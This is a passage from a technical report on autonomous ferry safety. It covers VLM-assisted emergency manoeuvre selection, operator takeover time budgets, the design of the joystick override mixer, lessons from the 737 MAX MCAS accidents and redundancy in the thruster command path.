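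Station-keeping should therefore have entry conditions like any other manoeuvre. A harbour ferry's might read: "Hold position, unless the ferry is in the fairway, the current exceeds 1.5 knots or there is a strong heat source within 50 metres. In those cases, back away along the track just covered." The ferry can make these checks without a VLM, using a chart, a current estimate and an infrared camera with some means of measuring range, so they still work when the model does not respond.

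### What the restriction does not guarantee

A margin set in pixels represents a shorter distance at closer range. For a simple camera, the sideways distance in metres is roughly the number of pixels times the range in metres, divided by the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an ordinary value chosen here for illustration, 40 pixels correspond to 4 metres at a range of 100 metres, 0.8 metres at 20 metres and 0.2 metres at 5 metres. The milliAmpere1 is 2.8 metres wide, so its side is 1.4 metres from its centreline. With that camera, a path could pass the filter and still make the hull hit a buoy 20 metres ahead.

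Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the margin is most critical close to the vessel, and suggest adding sensors that measure range, such as lidar or radar. The margin should then be in metres and include half the ship's width, the positioning error and the clearance the hazard requires. Waves add another error, because on a boat with the same camera, a two-degree pitch shifts the picture by about 35 pixels, nearly the whole margin, unless the software corrects for it.

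The filter also misses anything the camera can't detect, including a boat coming up from behind, a swimmer beside the hull, and most things at night or in heavy rain. The mask shows where there is water but not how deep it is, so the filter can't distinguish a path over a submerged reef from one over a deep channel. A ship that leaves sheltered, familiar water also needs to check every candidate against a chart.

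All the numbered paths lead forward, which is a serious limitation when the hazard is straight ahead. In the simulated fire scenes, the VLM's choices brought the vessel an average of 0.3 metres closer to the fire over the first ten seconds, before the distance began to grow. The list did not include backing away, but a designer could add it, with a rear camera to check the water behind. The list could also include actions other than movement, such as sounding the horn or radioing nearby vessels, which have little downside and can accompany any path.

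Finally, the system decides once per alert and doesn't replan. The VLM takes 30 seconds to answer and the vessel takes 39 seconds to follow a 20-metre path, so by the end of the manoeuvre the picture it is acting on is 69 seconds old. A dinghy at three knots covers more than 100 metres in that time.

Christensen and colleagues recommend a faster model that re-evaluates the scene repeatedly. A simpler first step would be to run only the filter on each new image and stop the vessel if its path is no longer clear, provided that stopping is safe there. The software already projects the fixed path onto the camera image for display, so it has most of what this check requires.

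### A fixed rule, an optimiser or a VLM

The simplest way to choose from a list is to apply a fixed rule. Christensen and colleagues tested several such rules on the same scenes and filtered paths. The table shows the number of scenes in which people accepted each rule's result.

| Rule | Fire (10) | Diver's flag (10) | Person in water (10) | Sign (10) | All (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
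| Take the path furthest to starboard | 5 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| Take the path with the most clearance in pixels | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Take the path that goes furthest forward | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Keep the present heading | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

No single rule works for every hazard, but holding position for fires and signs and going to starboard for flags and people in the water would score 27 scenes out of 40 (6 + 7 + 7 + 7), the same as the best VLM. This combination was chosen with hindsight, but so was the VLM, which was the best of 21 configurations on these scenes. The VLM picked the option people liked most in 19 scenes, against 13 for the combination.

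This suggests that much of the benefit comes from identifying the type of hazard. A system could use the VLM only to name the hazard, then look up the manoeuvre in a table that the master has approved. That would be easier to test than a free choice among fifteen lines, but cruder. In the milliAmpere1 trial the buoy was on the right, so a table entry of "go to starboard" would probably have taken the vessel towards the diver. The table needs entries such as "move to the side away from the flag", and a cautious entry for hazards that fit no category.

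A classical optimiser replaces the fixed rule with a calculation, as ordinary collision-avoidance software does when it gives each simulated manoeuvre a penalty. The method that Johansen and colleagues describe is an early version of this approach, now called scenario-based model predictive control. It combines 13 changes of course, from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right, with four propulsion commands: keep speed, slow ahead, stop and full reverse. The software simulates all 52 combinations, including the effects of wind and current, and gives each a hazard score:

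H = max(C × R + κ × μ) + f + g

The maximum is over all obstacles and all moments in the simulated period. C is the penalty for a collision and grows with the square of the relative speed. R is the collision risk, which is zero while the obstacle stays outside a chosen safety distance and rises steeply inside it. With the researchers' typical settings, halving the distance within that zone multiplies R by 16. The term μ is 1 if the manoeuvre breaks certain collision regulations and 0 otherwise, and κ is its weight. The term f penalises departures from the planned course and speed, and g penalises the risk of running aground.

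The software carries out the combination with the lowest score and repeats the calculation about every five seconds. It also penalises switching from the previous choice, so the ship doesn't swerve back and forth between two similar options. Because it evaluates all 52 combinations, it always finds the lowest score among them. But a low score means safety only if the formula accounts for whatever makes the situation dangerous.

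It does not with a diver's flag, because the score covers only the buoy. Low speed makes this worse because C is a hundred times smaller at one knot than at ten, so even a path inside the safety distance can have a low C.

But the formula also offers a remedy, because the safety distance and collision cost can differ between obstacles. If a VLM labelled the buoy "diver's flag", the software could raise the safety distance to 50 metres and let the optimiser plan a route around it. Christensen and colleagues propose something similar, combining VLMs with several sensors and repeated replanning. They compared their selector only with the simple rules in the table, not with a full optimiser, so it is unclear how much the VLM would add to a good optimiser.

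The optimiser also has weaknesses. Johansen and colleagues tested it only in simulation and left out narrow channels, where a harbour ferry spends much of its time. The optimiser's many settings affect each other and can take a long time to tune. Turning the collision regulations into algorithms also remains a challenge, according to the review *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026).

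Much of the other 2026 work on language models at sea concerns tasks other than emergency manoeuvres. *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026) compares models that plan inspection missions for a surface vessel and a drone, and finds that OpenAI's GPT-4o best balances correctness, success and speed. *Language-Grounded Semantic Target Navigation for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2026) and *RiverVLN* (2026) study vessels that use language to navigate. A person can read and approve a mission plan before departure, so good results in planning are weak evidence of how models would perform in emergencies.

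*JaxNaviSim* (2026) is more relevant, although it concerns learned navigation in general, not VLMs. In its simulated anchorages and traffic lanes, policies trained on data usually reached their destinations but often collided. Adding a step that uses prediction to refine their actions substantially reduced the collisions. This supports keeping a separate check between any learned model and the thrusters.

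For a first ship, the most defensible arrangement is probably to let the VLM only add caution. It could enlarge the safety distance around an object or rule out a path, while the optimiser and the filter determine what is physically clear. If the VLM mistakenly detected a diver's flag, the ship would usually just take a detour. In a narrow harbour, the mistake could also block every path and force the ship back to its default, which is one more reason to have a default other than holding position.

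## Working out how much time the operator has and needs

Even if the master has approved every manoeuvre on the list, the operator may take over too late to choose a different one. To check for this, a designer estimates the time until harm becomes unavoidable, subtracts the time before the operator gets an alert, and compares the remainder with the operator's takeover time. These times are hard to estimate accurately.

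### The response deadline

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, give this comparison an exact form. It uses two times, both for the same operational scenario:

- The response deadline, T_DL, is the minimum time for which the automation can keep the process or equipment operating safely.
- The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest the operator will need to reach the controls, gain awareness of the situation and be ready to act.

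Safe operation requires:

T_DL > T_MR

The rule compares the shortest time the ship may have with the longest time the operator may take. Suppose that, on average, a ferry stays safe for 90 seconds and its operators need 60 seconds. The ferry still fails the rule if its shortest safe time is 40 seconds or its slowest operator needs two minutes.

Rødseth and colleagues suggest rough values for T_MR of one minute for someone who is awake but busy with another task, and 20 minutes for a crew who are asleep. They also distinguish automation that can calculate its own deadline from automation that can't. In the first case the operator can leave the controls and rely on an alert, but in the second the operator has to judge how long it is safe to be away. Hazards like the diver's flag mostly fall under the second case, because software can't calculate a deadline for a flag it hasn't recognised.

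The deadline has to be counted from the alert:

T_DL = time until harm becomes unavoidable − time to detect the hazard − any further wait before the alert

The designer can remove most of the last term by having the software alert the operator at once and add the VLM's recommendation later. The operator can then start work while the model is still running, instead of losing all the time it takes to choose a manoeuvre.

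### Touching the controls and understanding the scene

Most research on takeover concerns cars. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers define takeover time differently. Some measure until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others measure until the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way.

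The choice of measure matters because touching the controls is close to a reflex, and the time it takes hardly changes between scenarios. A company that reports only this time can show the same good figure for an empty fjord and a crowded harbour. Even a deliberate input doesn't prove much, since the operator may be turning the ship the wrong way.

A better test records when the operator first touches the controls, when they can correctly say what the hazard is and where it lies, and when they first make an input that an experienced mariner would accept. Researchers have not settled on a way to measure the operator's understanding, and *A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026) calls for a systematic comparison of existing methods.

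Takeover times for cars are far too short to apply to ships. In one analysis that Liang and colleagues cite, the average takeover took 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. But a driver is already in the vehicle and can see the road by looking up, while a remote operator may first have to work out which ship raised the alarm.

Takeover times in cars are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses, and the same is probably true on vessels. A time budget based on the average is therefore too short for many people. Liang and colleagues propose a budget equal to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer.

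### Takeover times at sea

Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, says that whether operators need "six seconds or six minutes" depends on how complex the situation is and how closely they have been following it. An officer who has watched an encounter develop from the bridge may need only seconds, while someone ashore who has been busy with another ship is more likely to need minutes.

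Few measurements of takeover time exist. Shyshova and colleagues ran some of the first takeover experiments on highly automated inland vessels in 2024. According to Christensen and colleagues, the results suggest that takeovers of more than 20 seconds can be expected even in simplified scenarios. That figure is better treated as a minimum than as a design value, because a working centre adds distractions and unfamiliar hazards.

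At the other end, *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) reports 47 master mariners' answers to an online questionnaire. It treats an ordinary crewed ship as if it were autonomous from the master's point of view, because the ship runs without the master until a junior officer calls for help. The master then has to reach the bridge, understand the problem and take over.

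| Situation | Average time to reach the bridge and understand | Average time available |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 minutes | Not asked |
| Routine calls | 6.1 minutes | Not asked |
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful call | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

The longest times masters said they needed were 10 minutes for emergencies and 30 minutes for routine calls. On average, the masters had time to spare, but one who needs 10 minutes would miss an 8.1-minute deadline. Masters' experience had practically no correlation with their stated times, so hiring more experienced masters may not shorten T_MR.

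Masters took about as long to respond to their most stressful call as to their most recent one, although they had two minutes less to spare. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that masters come as fast as they can and learn how urgent the problem is only when they arrive. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that operators will speed up when the deadline is short.

These figures were recalled rather than measured, and 47 masters are a small sample. The figures also include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a console doesn't have to make. But the masters had a colleague to brief them, while an operator taking over an uncrewed ship has only automatic messages. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 respondents rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms and automatic messages.

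A first design can reasonably allow 20 seconds for an attentive operator with a simple problem, 60 seconds for one who is awake but doing something else, and 180 seconds for one who has to come from elsewhere or make sense of a confusing scene. The company then has to replace these figures with the slowest times from its own trials. A controlled experiment with remote operators has shown that the difference between 20 and 60 seconds is large enough to affect how well they perform.

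### The software's own delay

A VLM generally takes longer to give a better answer, but only up to a point. Christensen and colleagues timed each model from request to answer and scored its understanding of the 40 harbour scenes.

| Model and reasoning setting | Average time per call | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.7 seconds | 0.830 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 7.1 seconds | 0.833 |
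| GPT-5, medium | 30.0 seconds | 0.866 |
| GPT-5, high | 59.2 seconds | 0.866 |

Increasing the response time from 30 to 59 seconds did not improve results overall, and the seven-second setting scored only 0.033 lower. The researchers would use a model that answers in under 10 seconds and turn to a slower one when there is time. However, slower reasoning models tended to do better on the diver's flag, so the sea trial used the medium setting and waited 30 seconds.

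Newer models have replaced these, so the older times are useful mainly as a warning of how much delays can vary. A builder has to measure the chosen model's delay over the ship's own connection, because the network and the supplier's servers add to it. The designer should set a time limit on the call, say 15 seconds, after which the ship goes to its default manoeuvre. The time budget should again avoid the average and use this limit, which is the longest the software can wait. A smaller model running on board would probably make the delay more predictable, though its answers would need their own tests.

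The trial vessel started from rest, but a vessel travelling at 6 knots, or 3.09 metres a second, covers 93 metres in 30 seconds. If the software fixed a 20-metre path in front of the bow at the moment of the alert, the vessel would have passed the whole path by the time an answer arrived 30 seconds later. Even a seven-second answer would come too late, because the vessel would already have travelled 22 metres.

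The software can work around this by drawing its candidate paths from where the vessel will be when the model responds, or by slowing the vessel before querying the model. Slowing first is simpler and also helps the operator. It doesn't require understanding the scene, so the software can start slowing the vessel as soon as it detects something unusual, provided no ship is close behind and the vessel can still steer.

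The drawback is false alarms. At the 4% false-alarm rate of Christensen and colleagues' monitor, a ferry that checked an image every 10 seconds would slow down unnecessarily about 14 times an hour, if the errors were spread evenly. Requiring two alarms in a row would prevent some of these slowdowns but delay the response by another 10 seconds, in which a ferry at 6 knots travels 31 metres. A gentler first response, such as slowing from 6 knots to 4, may be a better compromise.

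### A hazard 400 metres ahead

Suppose the vessel is doing 6 knots when a stationary hazard comes into view 400 metres ahead. It will get there in about 130 seconds. If the software takes two seconds to detect the hazard and alerts the operator immediately, the three takeover times work out as follows:

- With a 20-second takeover, the operator is ready after 22 seconds, with 332 metres left.
- With a 60-second takeover, the operator is ready after 62 seconds, with 209 metres left.
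- With a 180-second takeover, the vessel reaches the hazard 52 seconds before the operator is ready.

If the vessel slows to 1 knot after nine seconds, two for detection and seven for a fast model call, it will have covered 28 metres. The other 372 metres take about 12 minutes, which is ample even for the slowest operator. At this distance, slowing down matters much more than having a fast model, because a vessel that waited 32 seconds before slowing would still have more than 10 minutes.

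That calculation treats the change of speed as instantaneous. Real ships take time to slow down, so harm becomes unavoidable well before the ship reaches the hazard, once it can no longer stop or turn in time. The next table assumes that stopping is the only escape and that each ship brakes at a constant rate. The rates are invented for illustration. The deadlines count from the moment the hazard is 400 metres away.

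| Speed lost per second of braking | Distance to stop from 6 knots | Deadline if the ship keeps to 6 knots | Deadline if it starts slowing to 1 knot after 9 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s (a light ferry) | 48 m | 114 seconds | About 11 minutes |
| 0.02 m/s (a heavier ship) | 238 m | 52 seconds | About 6.6 minutes |
| 0.01 m/s (a very heavy ship) | 476 m | Already past | Already past |

An operator who needs 60 seconds can act in time on the light ferry but is about 10 seconds too late on the heavier ship. The heaviest ship can't stop short of the hazard. Even if it brakes continuously from the ninth second, it reaches it after just under three minutes, still moving at 2.8 knots. It has to turn instead, or approach more slowly. A real ship's braking rate changes with its speed and load, so the designer should use results from its stopping trials at full load.

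Turning is often the better escape, but then the deadline is harder to work out. On long, heavy inland vessels it is hard for a person to judge when it is too late to intervene. Hornig, Moser and colleagues, in *Three-Stage Predictive Warning System for Human Takeover in Automated Inland Vessels*, therefore let software calculate it. They add up three delays:

T_safety = T_prep + T_s + T_buffer = 40 + 5 + 5 = 50 seconds

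T_prep is the time the shipmaster needs to get ready. T_s allows for a hazard that appears just after the system's last check, and T_buffer allows for the calculation time. The system predicts where the vessel will be after 50 seconds and looks for a safe path from there. In the simulations, a 105-metre vessel moving at 2.5 metres a second would travel 125 metres in that time, more than its own length.

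The warning is green if the vessel can stay close to its planned route, yellow if the vessel needs an evasive manoeuvre or its outer safety margin is too small, and red if the path breaches a zone twice the vessel's length and width. Once the warning is red, the calculation can no longer find a path from the later position that keeps that zone clear, so a cautious designer would start the operator's takeover at yellow. The calculation leaves some extra margin because it assumes that the vessel only steers and never brakes. Hornig and colleagues tested the system on three simulated scenarios, so the 50 seconds are a worked example and not an established limit.

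Slowing down also gains much less time when the hazard is moving. If another boat approaches head-on at 6 knots, the two meet after 65 seconds. If the vessel slows to 1 knot after nine seconds, they still meet after about 105 seconds, even ignoring braking distance.

The 400 metres are an optimistic assumption for a diver's flag. With the illustrative camera used earlier, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a flag one metre wide appears 2.5 pixels wide at 400 metres. If the model needs 20 pixels to recognise it, the available time starts at 50 metres, which is 16 seconds away at 6 knots. The light ferry needs 48 metres to stop and travels another 6 during detection, so it would pass the flag before stopping. If a diver could surface 50 metres from the flag, this camera recognises the flag too late at any speed. A lens with four times the focal length would extend the range to 200 metres,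 but with a much narrower view.

### Authority in name only

An operator who has an override but no time to use it has authority in name only, and may still be blamed for the result. This objection is sound whenever the operator's maximum response time exceeds the deadline and the ship does nothing to extend it. On the heavier ship that keeps to 6 knots, the operator has 52 seconds. An operator who needs 180 seconds could not take over in time, even with a perfect joystick.

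Having time is also not enough if the operator does not know what will happen when it runs out. The cruise ship Viking Sky lost all power in a storm off Norway on 23 March 2019, with 1,373 people on board. Porathe reconstructs the events from interim findings and press reports. The generators' oil was low, and the automatic protection shut them down to prevent damage. The first alarm of the afternoon came at 13:37, the first generator stopped at 13:45 and the ship blacked out at 13:58. It drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the engineers restored power. The crew had eight minutes between the first alarm and the first shutdown, but presumably did not realise that the alarms would lead to one, and the system gave them no way to postpone it. On a remotely supervised ship, the alert should therefore include the deadline and what the software will do when it expires.

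The objection is much weaker when the software's first action only gives the operator more time. If the ferry slows to 1 knot under a rule that the master has approved, the operator has 11 minutes to decide how to pass the hazard. The software has made a small, easily reversed decision, and the operator still makes the important one. This works only if slowing down is safe, which it may not be in a fairway or beside a fire.

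A designer can find out how much room the operator needs from one formula, again for a ship that can only brake:

d > v × (t + T) + v² / (2a)

Here d is the distance at which the system can recognise the hazard, v is the ship's speed, t is the delay before the alert, T is the takeover time and a is the speed lost per second of braking. For the heavier ship, with a two-second delay, the formula offers the following choices:

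| Takeover time | Recognition distance needed at 6 knots | Highest speed if recognition happens at 400 m |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 306 m | 6 knots or more |
| 60 seconds | 430 m | 5.7 knots |
| 180 seconds | 800 m | 3.4 knots |

**Earlier alerts** lengthen d. Better cameras and radar help, as does marking known diving sites on the chart, which lets the software alert the operator before any flag is visible. But alerts can come too early. Liang and colleagues found that takeovers improve as the time budget rises above what the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, and an operator ashore could easily do the same.

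Lowering the speed is the most dependable remedy because it reduces both terms on the right of the formula, but it also costs the most. At 3.4 knots instead of 6, a two-kilometre crossing takes 19 minutes instead of 11, and a ferry company may decide that an attentive operator is cheaper.

A narrower OE can link the ship's permitted speed to how quickly its operator can respond. Porathe proposes operator readiness levels, each with a maximum response time, so that the ship's automation can adjust its behaviour to how soon a person should respond. The heavier ship's OE could then allow 5.7 knots while its operator is on 60-second readiness and 3.4 knots on 180-second readiness. If nobody confirms the shorter readiness, the ship keeps to the lower speed.

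Some hazards leave a remote operator too little time to intervene usefully. If a swimmer surfaces 30 metres ahead of the light ferry at 6 knots, the ferry reaches the swimmer in under 10 seconds and needs 48 metres to stop. Even a helmsman on board might not react in time. People can affect the outcome only by deciding beforehand how fast the ferry may go where people swim. An assessor should ask for a list of such cases, with the deadline and the slowest measured takeover time for each, and check that the master has seen it before approving the voyage plan.

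## Building an override that works immediately

An operator who reacts before the deadline still needs the thrusters to respond. At that moment the vessel has one set of thrusters but two commands, one from the software and one from the joystick. Each command specifies a force ahead or astern, a sideways force and a turning force. Software called the mixer combines the two commands into one, and the thrust allocation software then calculates the angle and power each thruster needs to carry it out.

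The mixer's rule determines how soon the operator overrides the AI system and what happens when the operator lets go of the joystick. Some otherwise sensible designs handle the release badly.

### A switch, a blend or a latch

A hard switch sends either the operator's command or the software's to the thrusters and discards the other. The operator's command replaces the software's when the joystick moves past a small threshold, and the software's command resumes when the stick returns to the centre. This design has the shortest delay. It is also the easiest to test, since the thrusters receive only one command at a time and the log records its source. But thrust can jump from full ahead to full astern, which strains the machinery and may knock over a standing passenger. Anyone who brushes against the joystick also takes control immediately.

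Blending adds the operator's and the software's commands in changing proportions, so thrust changes gradually and a brief knock on the stick has less effect. Christensen and colleagues chose it for the milliAmpere1 so that control would change seamlessly and return to the software if the signal failed partway through. All five of their operators used it to take over safely at low speed in a sheltered basin. During the transition, however, the vessel follows neither command exactly, so an investigator may later struggle to establish who was steering.

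A latch keeps the operator in control after the stick returns to the centre, until they deliberately give control back. A centred stick then means no thrust, as most people would expect. The latch governs only the return of control, so a designer can combine it with a switch or a blend. It also suits a clause in IMO's Code on emergency alarms, under which operators should be able to take control "until the emergency is over". However, if the operator walks away or the link fails while the latch is on, nobody may be steering.

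### What the first push on the joystick achieves

The mixer on the milliAmpere1 uses this rule:

command = (1 − α) × software + (0.5 + 0.5α) × human

Both inputs run from −1 (full astern) to +1 (full ahead) along the ship's length. The same rule applies to sideways and turning forces. The blending factor α is 0 under automatic steering and 1 when the operator has full control. Once the joystick passes its threshold, α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a transition time T.

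Suppose the software orders full ahead and the operator pulls the stick fully astern.

| Time since the operator pulled the stick | α | Software's part | Operator's part | Resulting command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| T/3 | 0.33 | +0.67 | −0.67 | 0 |
| T/2 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2T/3 | 0.67 | +0.33 | −0.83 | −0.50 |
| T | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For the first third of the transition, the thrusters push ahead while the operator holds the stick fully astern. Over the whole transition, they deliver only a quarter of the astern push that an instant switch would give. If T is four seconds, an illustrative value, the net push over those four seconds is the same as if the operator had made an instant switch a second and a half late. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured on the vessel, and real thrusters add their own delay.

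Christensen and colleagues describe the rule as guaranteeing at least 50% human authority. The 50% is the weight on the joystick's command. The software's command still has full weight at the start, so it can outweigh the operator's for a while when the two directly conflict.

At the first instant, the command is the software's force plus half the operator's. With the stick fully astern, the command is the software's force minus 0.5, which is negative only if the software is using less than half of full force. More generally, the operator prevails at once only if the stick is deflected by more than twice the software's force. That means more than half a stick if the software is using 25% of full force, or just over a fifth if it is using 10%.

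The override therefore includes a cap on the manoeuvre's force. The sea trial probably met this condition most of the time, because the vessel manoeuvred at one knot instead of the usual two. Water resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, so steady running at one knot takes about a quarter of the force needed at two. Accelerating from rest or countering a current takes more.

The cap should apply to the force the software commands, not the force in its plan. A path-following controller corrects for a push from the operator just as it corrects for a gust of wind, by adding force in the other direction. If a manoeuvre is planned at 20% of full force, the commanded force could rise well above 50% once the operator starts pushing the vessel off its path.

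A vessel holding position with its force capped at half can withstand only about 71% of the wind speed it otherwise could, because wind force grows with the square of wind speed. The designer should write the lower wind speed into the OE.

A force cap does not cure every problem with the formula:

- An operator may want to slow down without reversing. If the software orders 60% ahead and the operator sets the stick to 30% ahead, the command first rises to 75%. It does not fall below the original 60% until T/3.
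- Two reasonable manoeuvres can add up to a bad one. If the software steers left of a buoy with 40% of full sideways force and the operator steers right with 80%, the sideways forces cancel at first and the vessel carries on towards the buoy.
- A push below the threshold enters the sum at half weight but never starts the transition, so a gentle, persistent correction never removes the software's command.
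- An operator who wants no thrust at all has no way to ask for it, because a centred stick leaves α at 0 and the software in control.

A small change to the formula fixes the first two problems. The mixer can drop the software's command to zero as soon as the stick passes the threshold, while the operator's command still builds up from half to full weight. In the head-on example, the command would then start at −0.5 and reach −1 at T. The jump at the start is larger than with blending, but the thruster drives can limit how fast thrust changes. The operator also loses any help the software was giving against wind and current, which is a real disadvantage for a beginner in a crosswind. On balance, the change is worth these drawbacks, because the software should never keep driving the vessel forward after the operator pulls back on the stick.

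### What happens when the operator lets go

When an operator with full control lets the stick return to the centre, the milliAmpere1's rule keeps α at 1 for a time T, then lowers it to 0 over another T. With T at four seconds, the vessel coasts for four seconds after the release. The software regains half its command after six seconds and all of it after eight.

This rule works well if the signal has dropped, because the software stops the vessel from drifting without anyone in charge. It is harmful if the operator is still there and meant to coast. For example, an operator might approach a dock at one knot and centre the stick three metres out to let the boat drift in. Four seconds later, the boat has covered about two metres, and the software starts to push with a metre to go.

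The direction of that push depends on the software's target. If the target is still a position 30 metres back, the software may command as much force as it can to return there. The fallback manoeuvre ends when the operator takes over, so the old path should no longer apply and the designer has to specify a new target. The vessel's present position is usually the safest choice, provided the earlier conditions for holding position are met.

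The published rule also has no case for an operator who releases the stick before α reaches 1, as someone might after a quick dab to the left. One programmer might freeze α and another might let it fall at once, so their vessels would respond differently to the same hand movement. A specification should list every combination of stick position, α and time since release.

When the vessel receives no joystick input, the operator may have chosen no thrust or the link may have failed. The vessel can tell these apart if the console sends a heartbeat, a short message repeated several times a second even when nobody touches the stick. If the stick is centred and the heartbeat continues, the console and the link are working, and the vessel should coast. If the heartbeat stops, the vessel should discard the last joystick command and start its approved response to a lost link.

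With a heartbeat in place, the designer can choose between three remedies for an unwanted return to software. They work best together.

**A warning before reversion** is the smallest change. The console sounds a tone and counts down, and the operator presses a key to keep control. This needs much more than four seconds, and it gives an operator who is docking one more thing to do.

With a latch, the operator can coast for as long as necessary without touching anything. But a heartbeat only shows that the console is running, even if the operator has fainted or turned to another ferry. The latch therefore needs a reminder after a period without input and, if nobody responds, a limited action such as holding position. That action is also a reversion, but it comes after a clear alarm and leaves the voyage plan suspended.

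An explicit return command makes giving control back to the software as deliberate as taking it. The operator presses a button, learns what the software will do next and confirms. This takes a few seconds, which matter little once the emergency is over. Operators may forget, in which case the ferry stays where it is and runs late.

### MCAS, which resumed after pilots countered it

The Boeing 737 MAX shows why software should not resume control just because a person has stopped correcting it. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight software that did not use AI. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse it with trim switches on the control wheel. The US Federal Aviation Administration's review, FAA (2020),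 found that releasing those switches reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again after five seconds if the sensor reading was still high.

On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. In the final phase of the flight, the software commanded nose-down movements more than 20 times in six minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The crew fully countered all but the last few, which they countered only partly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

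Each activation moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position, so any movement the crew left uncorrected added up. Eventually they could not hold the nose up by pulling on the control column. KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation board, found that the pull required exceeded 100 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts a nose-down trim command, but the design disabled this while MCAS was operating. The crew also did not understand that the system would reactivate when they released the switches.

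Disconnecting the motor that moves the stabiliser did work, as long as it stayed disconnected. On the same aircraft's previous flight, a different crew used the cutout switches, which stop electric commands from reaching the motor. When the captain turned the switches back to normal, the problem returned almost immediately, so the captain cut the motor out again. The crew flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

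The same switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, which was a serious drawback. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the flight data indicate that the crew used the switches while the aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The data also suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact. The pilots then made two brief trim inputs. Five seconds later, according to the NTSB report, the software pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

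On both the 737 MAX and the milliAmpere1, the software can eventually resume after a person releases a control. This similarity is important but narrow. A ferry at one knot gives its operator far more time than a diving aircraft gives its pilots, and the ferry's thrust does not accumulate as the stabiliser's tilt did. Both 737 MAX accidents also had other causes, including a wrongly calibrated sensor on the Lion Air aircraft.

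Under the FAA's description of Boeing's redesigned MCAS, pilots can pause an activation with the trim switches. After they let go, the software may complete only the rest of that activation, and it cannot start another until the angle of attack has returned to a low value. Its total effect is limited so that pilots keep enough control to counter it, and it does not act if the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees. This is a good argument for giving a vessel both a latch and a force cap, so that the operator can still overpower the system if the latch fails.

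The accidents also discredit the common practice of justifying an override by assuming that people will respond quickly. KNKT reports that Boeing's safety assessment assumed pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser but left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The FAA later required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how promptly the crew carried out a procedure. Likewise, a vessel's designer should not rely on the joystick to make a manoeuvre safe if somebody would have to stop it within three seconds.

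### Parts that both commands depend on

The override should be independent of the system it controls, but the two cannot be completely separate because both send commands to the same thrusters. A workable interpretation is that no single fault in the navigation software, or in the computer that runs it, should be able to block the override. This is consistent with clause 7.9 of IMO's Code, under which layers of protection should be mainly independent and designers should consider both single failures and events that affect several systems at once.

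On the milliAmpere1, the mixer combines the software and human commands before thrust allocation. Christensen and colleagues placed it there so that the thrusters' limits apply equally to software, human and blended commands. This is sound control engineering because a blend can reach 150% of full force when both commands point the same way. However, both commands then depend on everything after the mixer. The table traces the command route for a vessel of this type, with illustrative faults and remedies.

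| Part | Who depends on it | What one fault can do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick and console | Operator | The joystick fails and the software carries on | A second console and a separately wired stop button |
| Radio link | Operator, and the software if its VLM runs online | The model's answer and the override both fail to arrive | A second link over a different network |
| Navigation computer | Software, and the operator if the mixer runs on it | The computer freezes and the thrusters keep to their last command | A separate controller that notices the freeze |
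| Mixer | Both | α sticks at 0, so full astern never overcomes full ahead | A path around the mixer |
| Thrust allocation | Both | Thrusters turn to the wrong angles, whoever is steering | A simple backup allocation |
| Thrusters and power supply | Both | The vessel can't carry out either command | Spare thrusters, split power supplies and an anchor |

The IMO expects the link to keep its capacity after a single failure, so a second link is needed to meet that expectation. Two modems on the same mobile network may not be enough, because one failed mast can disconnect both. When capacity falls, the most important data should go first. An override command takes a few bytes and live video takes millions, so the command should never wait behind the video.

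The middle three rows require a bypass. A small onboard controller, with its own power supply and connection to the radio receivers, can sit just before the thruster drives. Normally it passes the navigation computer's commands through. When it receives an override, it disconnects that computer and drives the thrusters directly from the joystick, using a simple fixed rule. The milliAmpere1 already keeps its thrusters at fixed angles for low-speed positioning, so such a rule would be practical on a vessel like it. Steering would be less precise, but acceptable for escaping danger.

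The bypass is also a new part that can fail and cut off a working navigation system. The designer has to choose whether a failed bypass lets commands through or stops the thrusters. For a ferry in traffic, it should probably let them through and raise an alarm, because a sudden loss of thrust in front of another ship would be worse than a few minutes without a bypass. The ferry should then end its trip at the nearest suitable dock.

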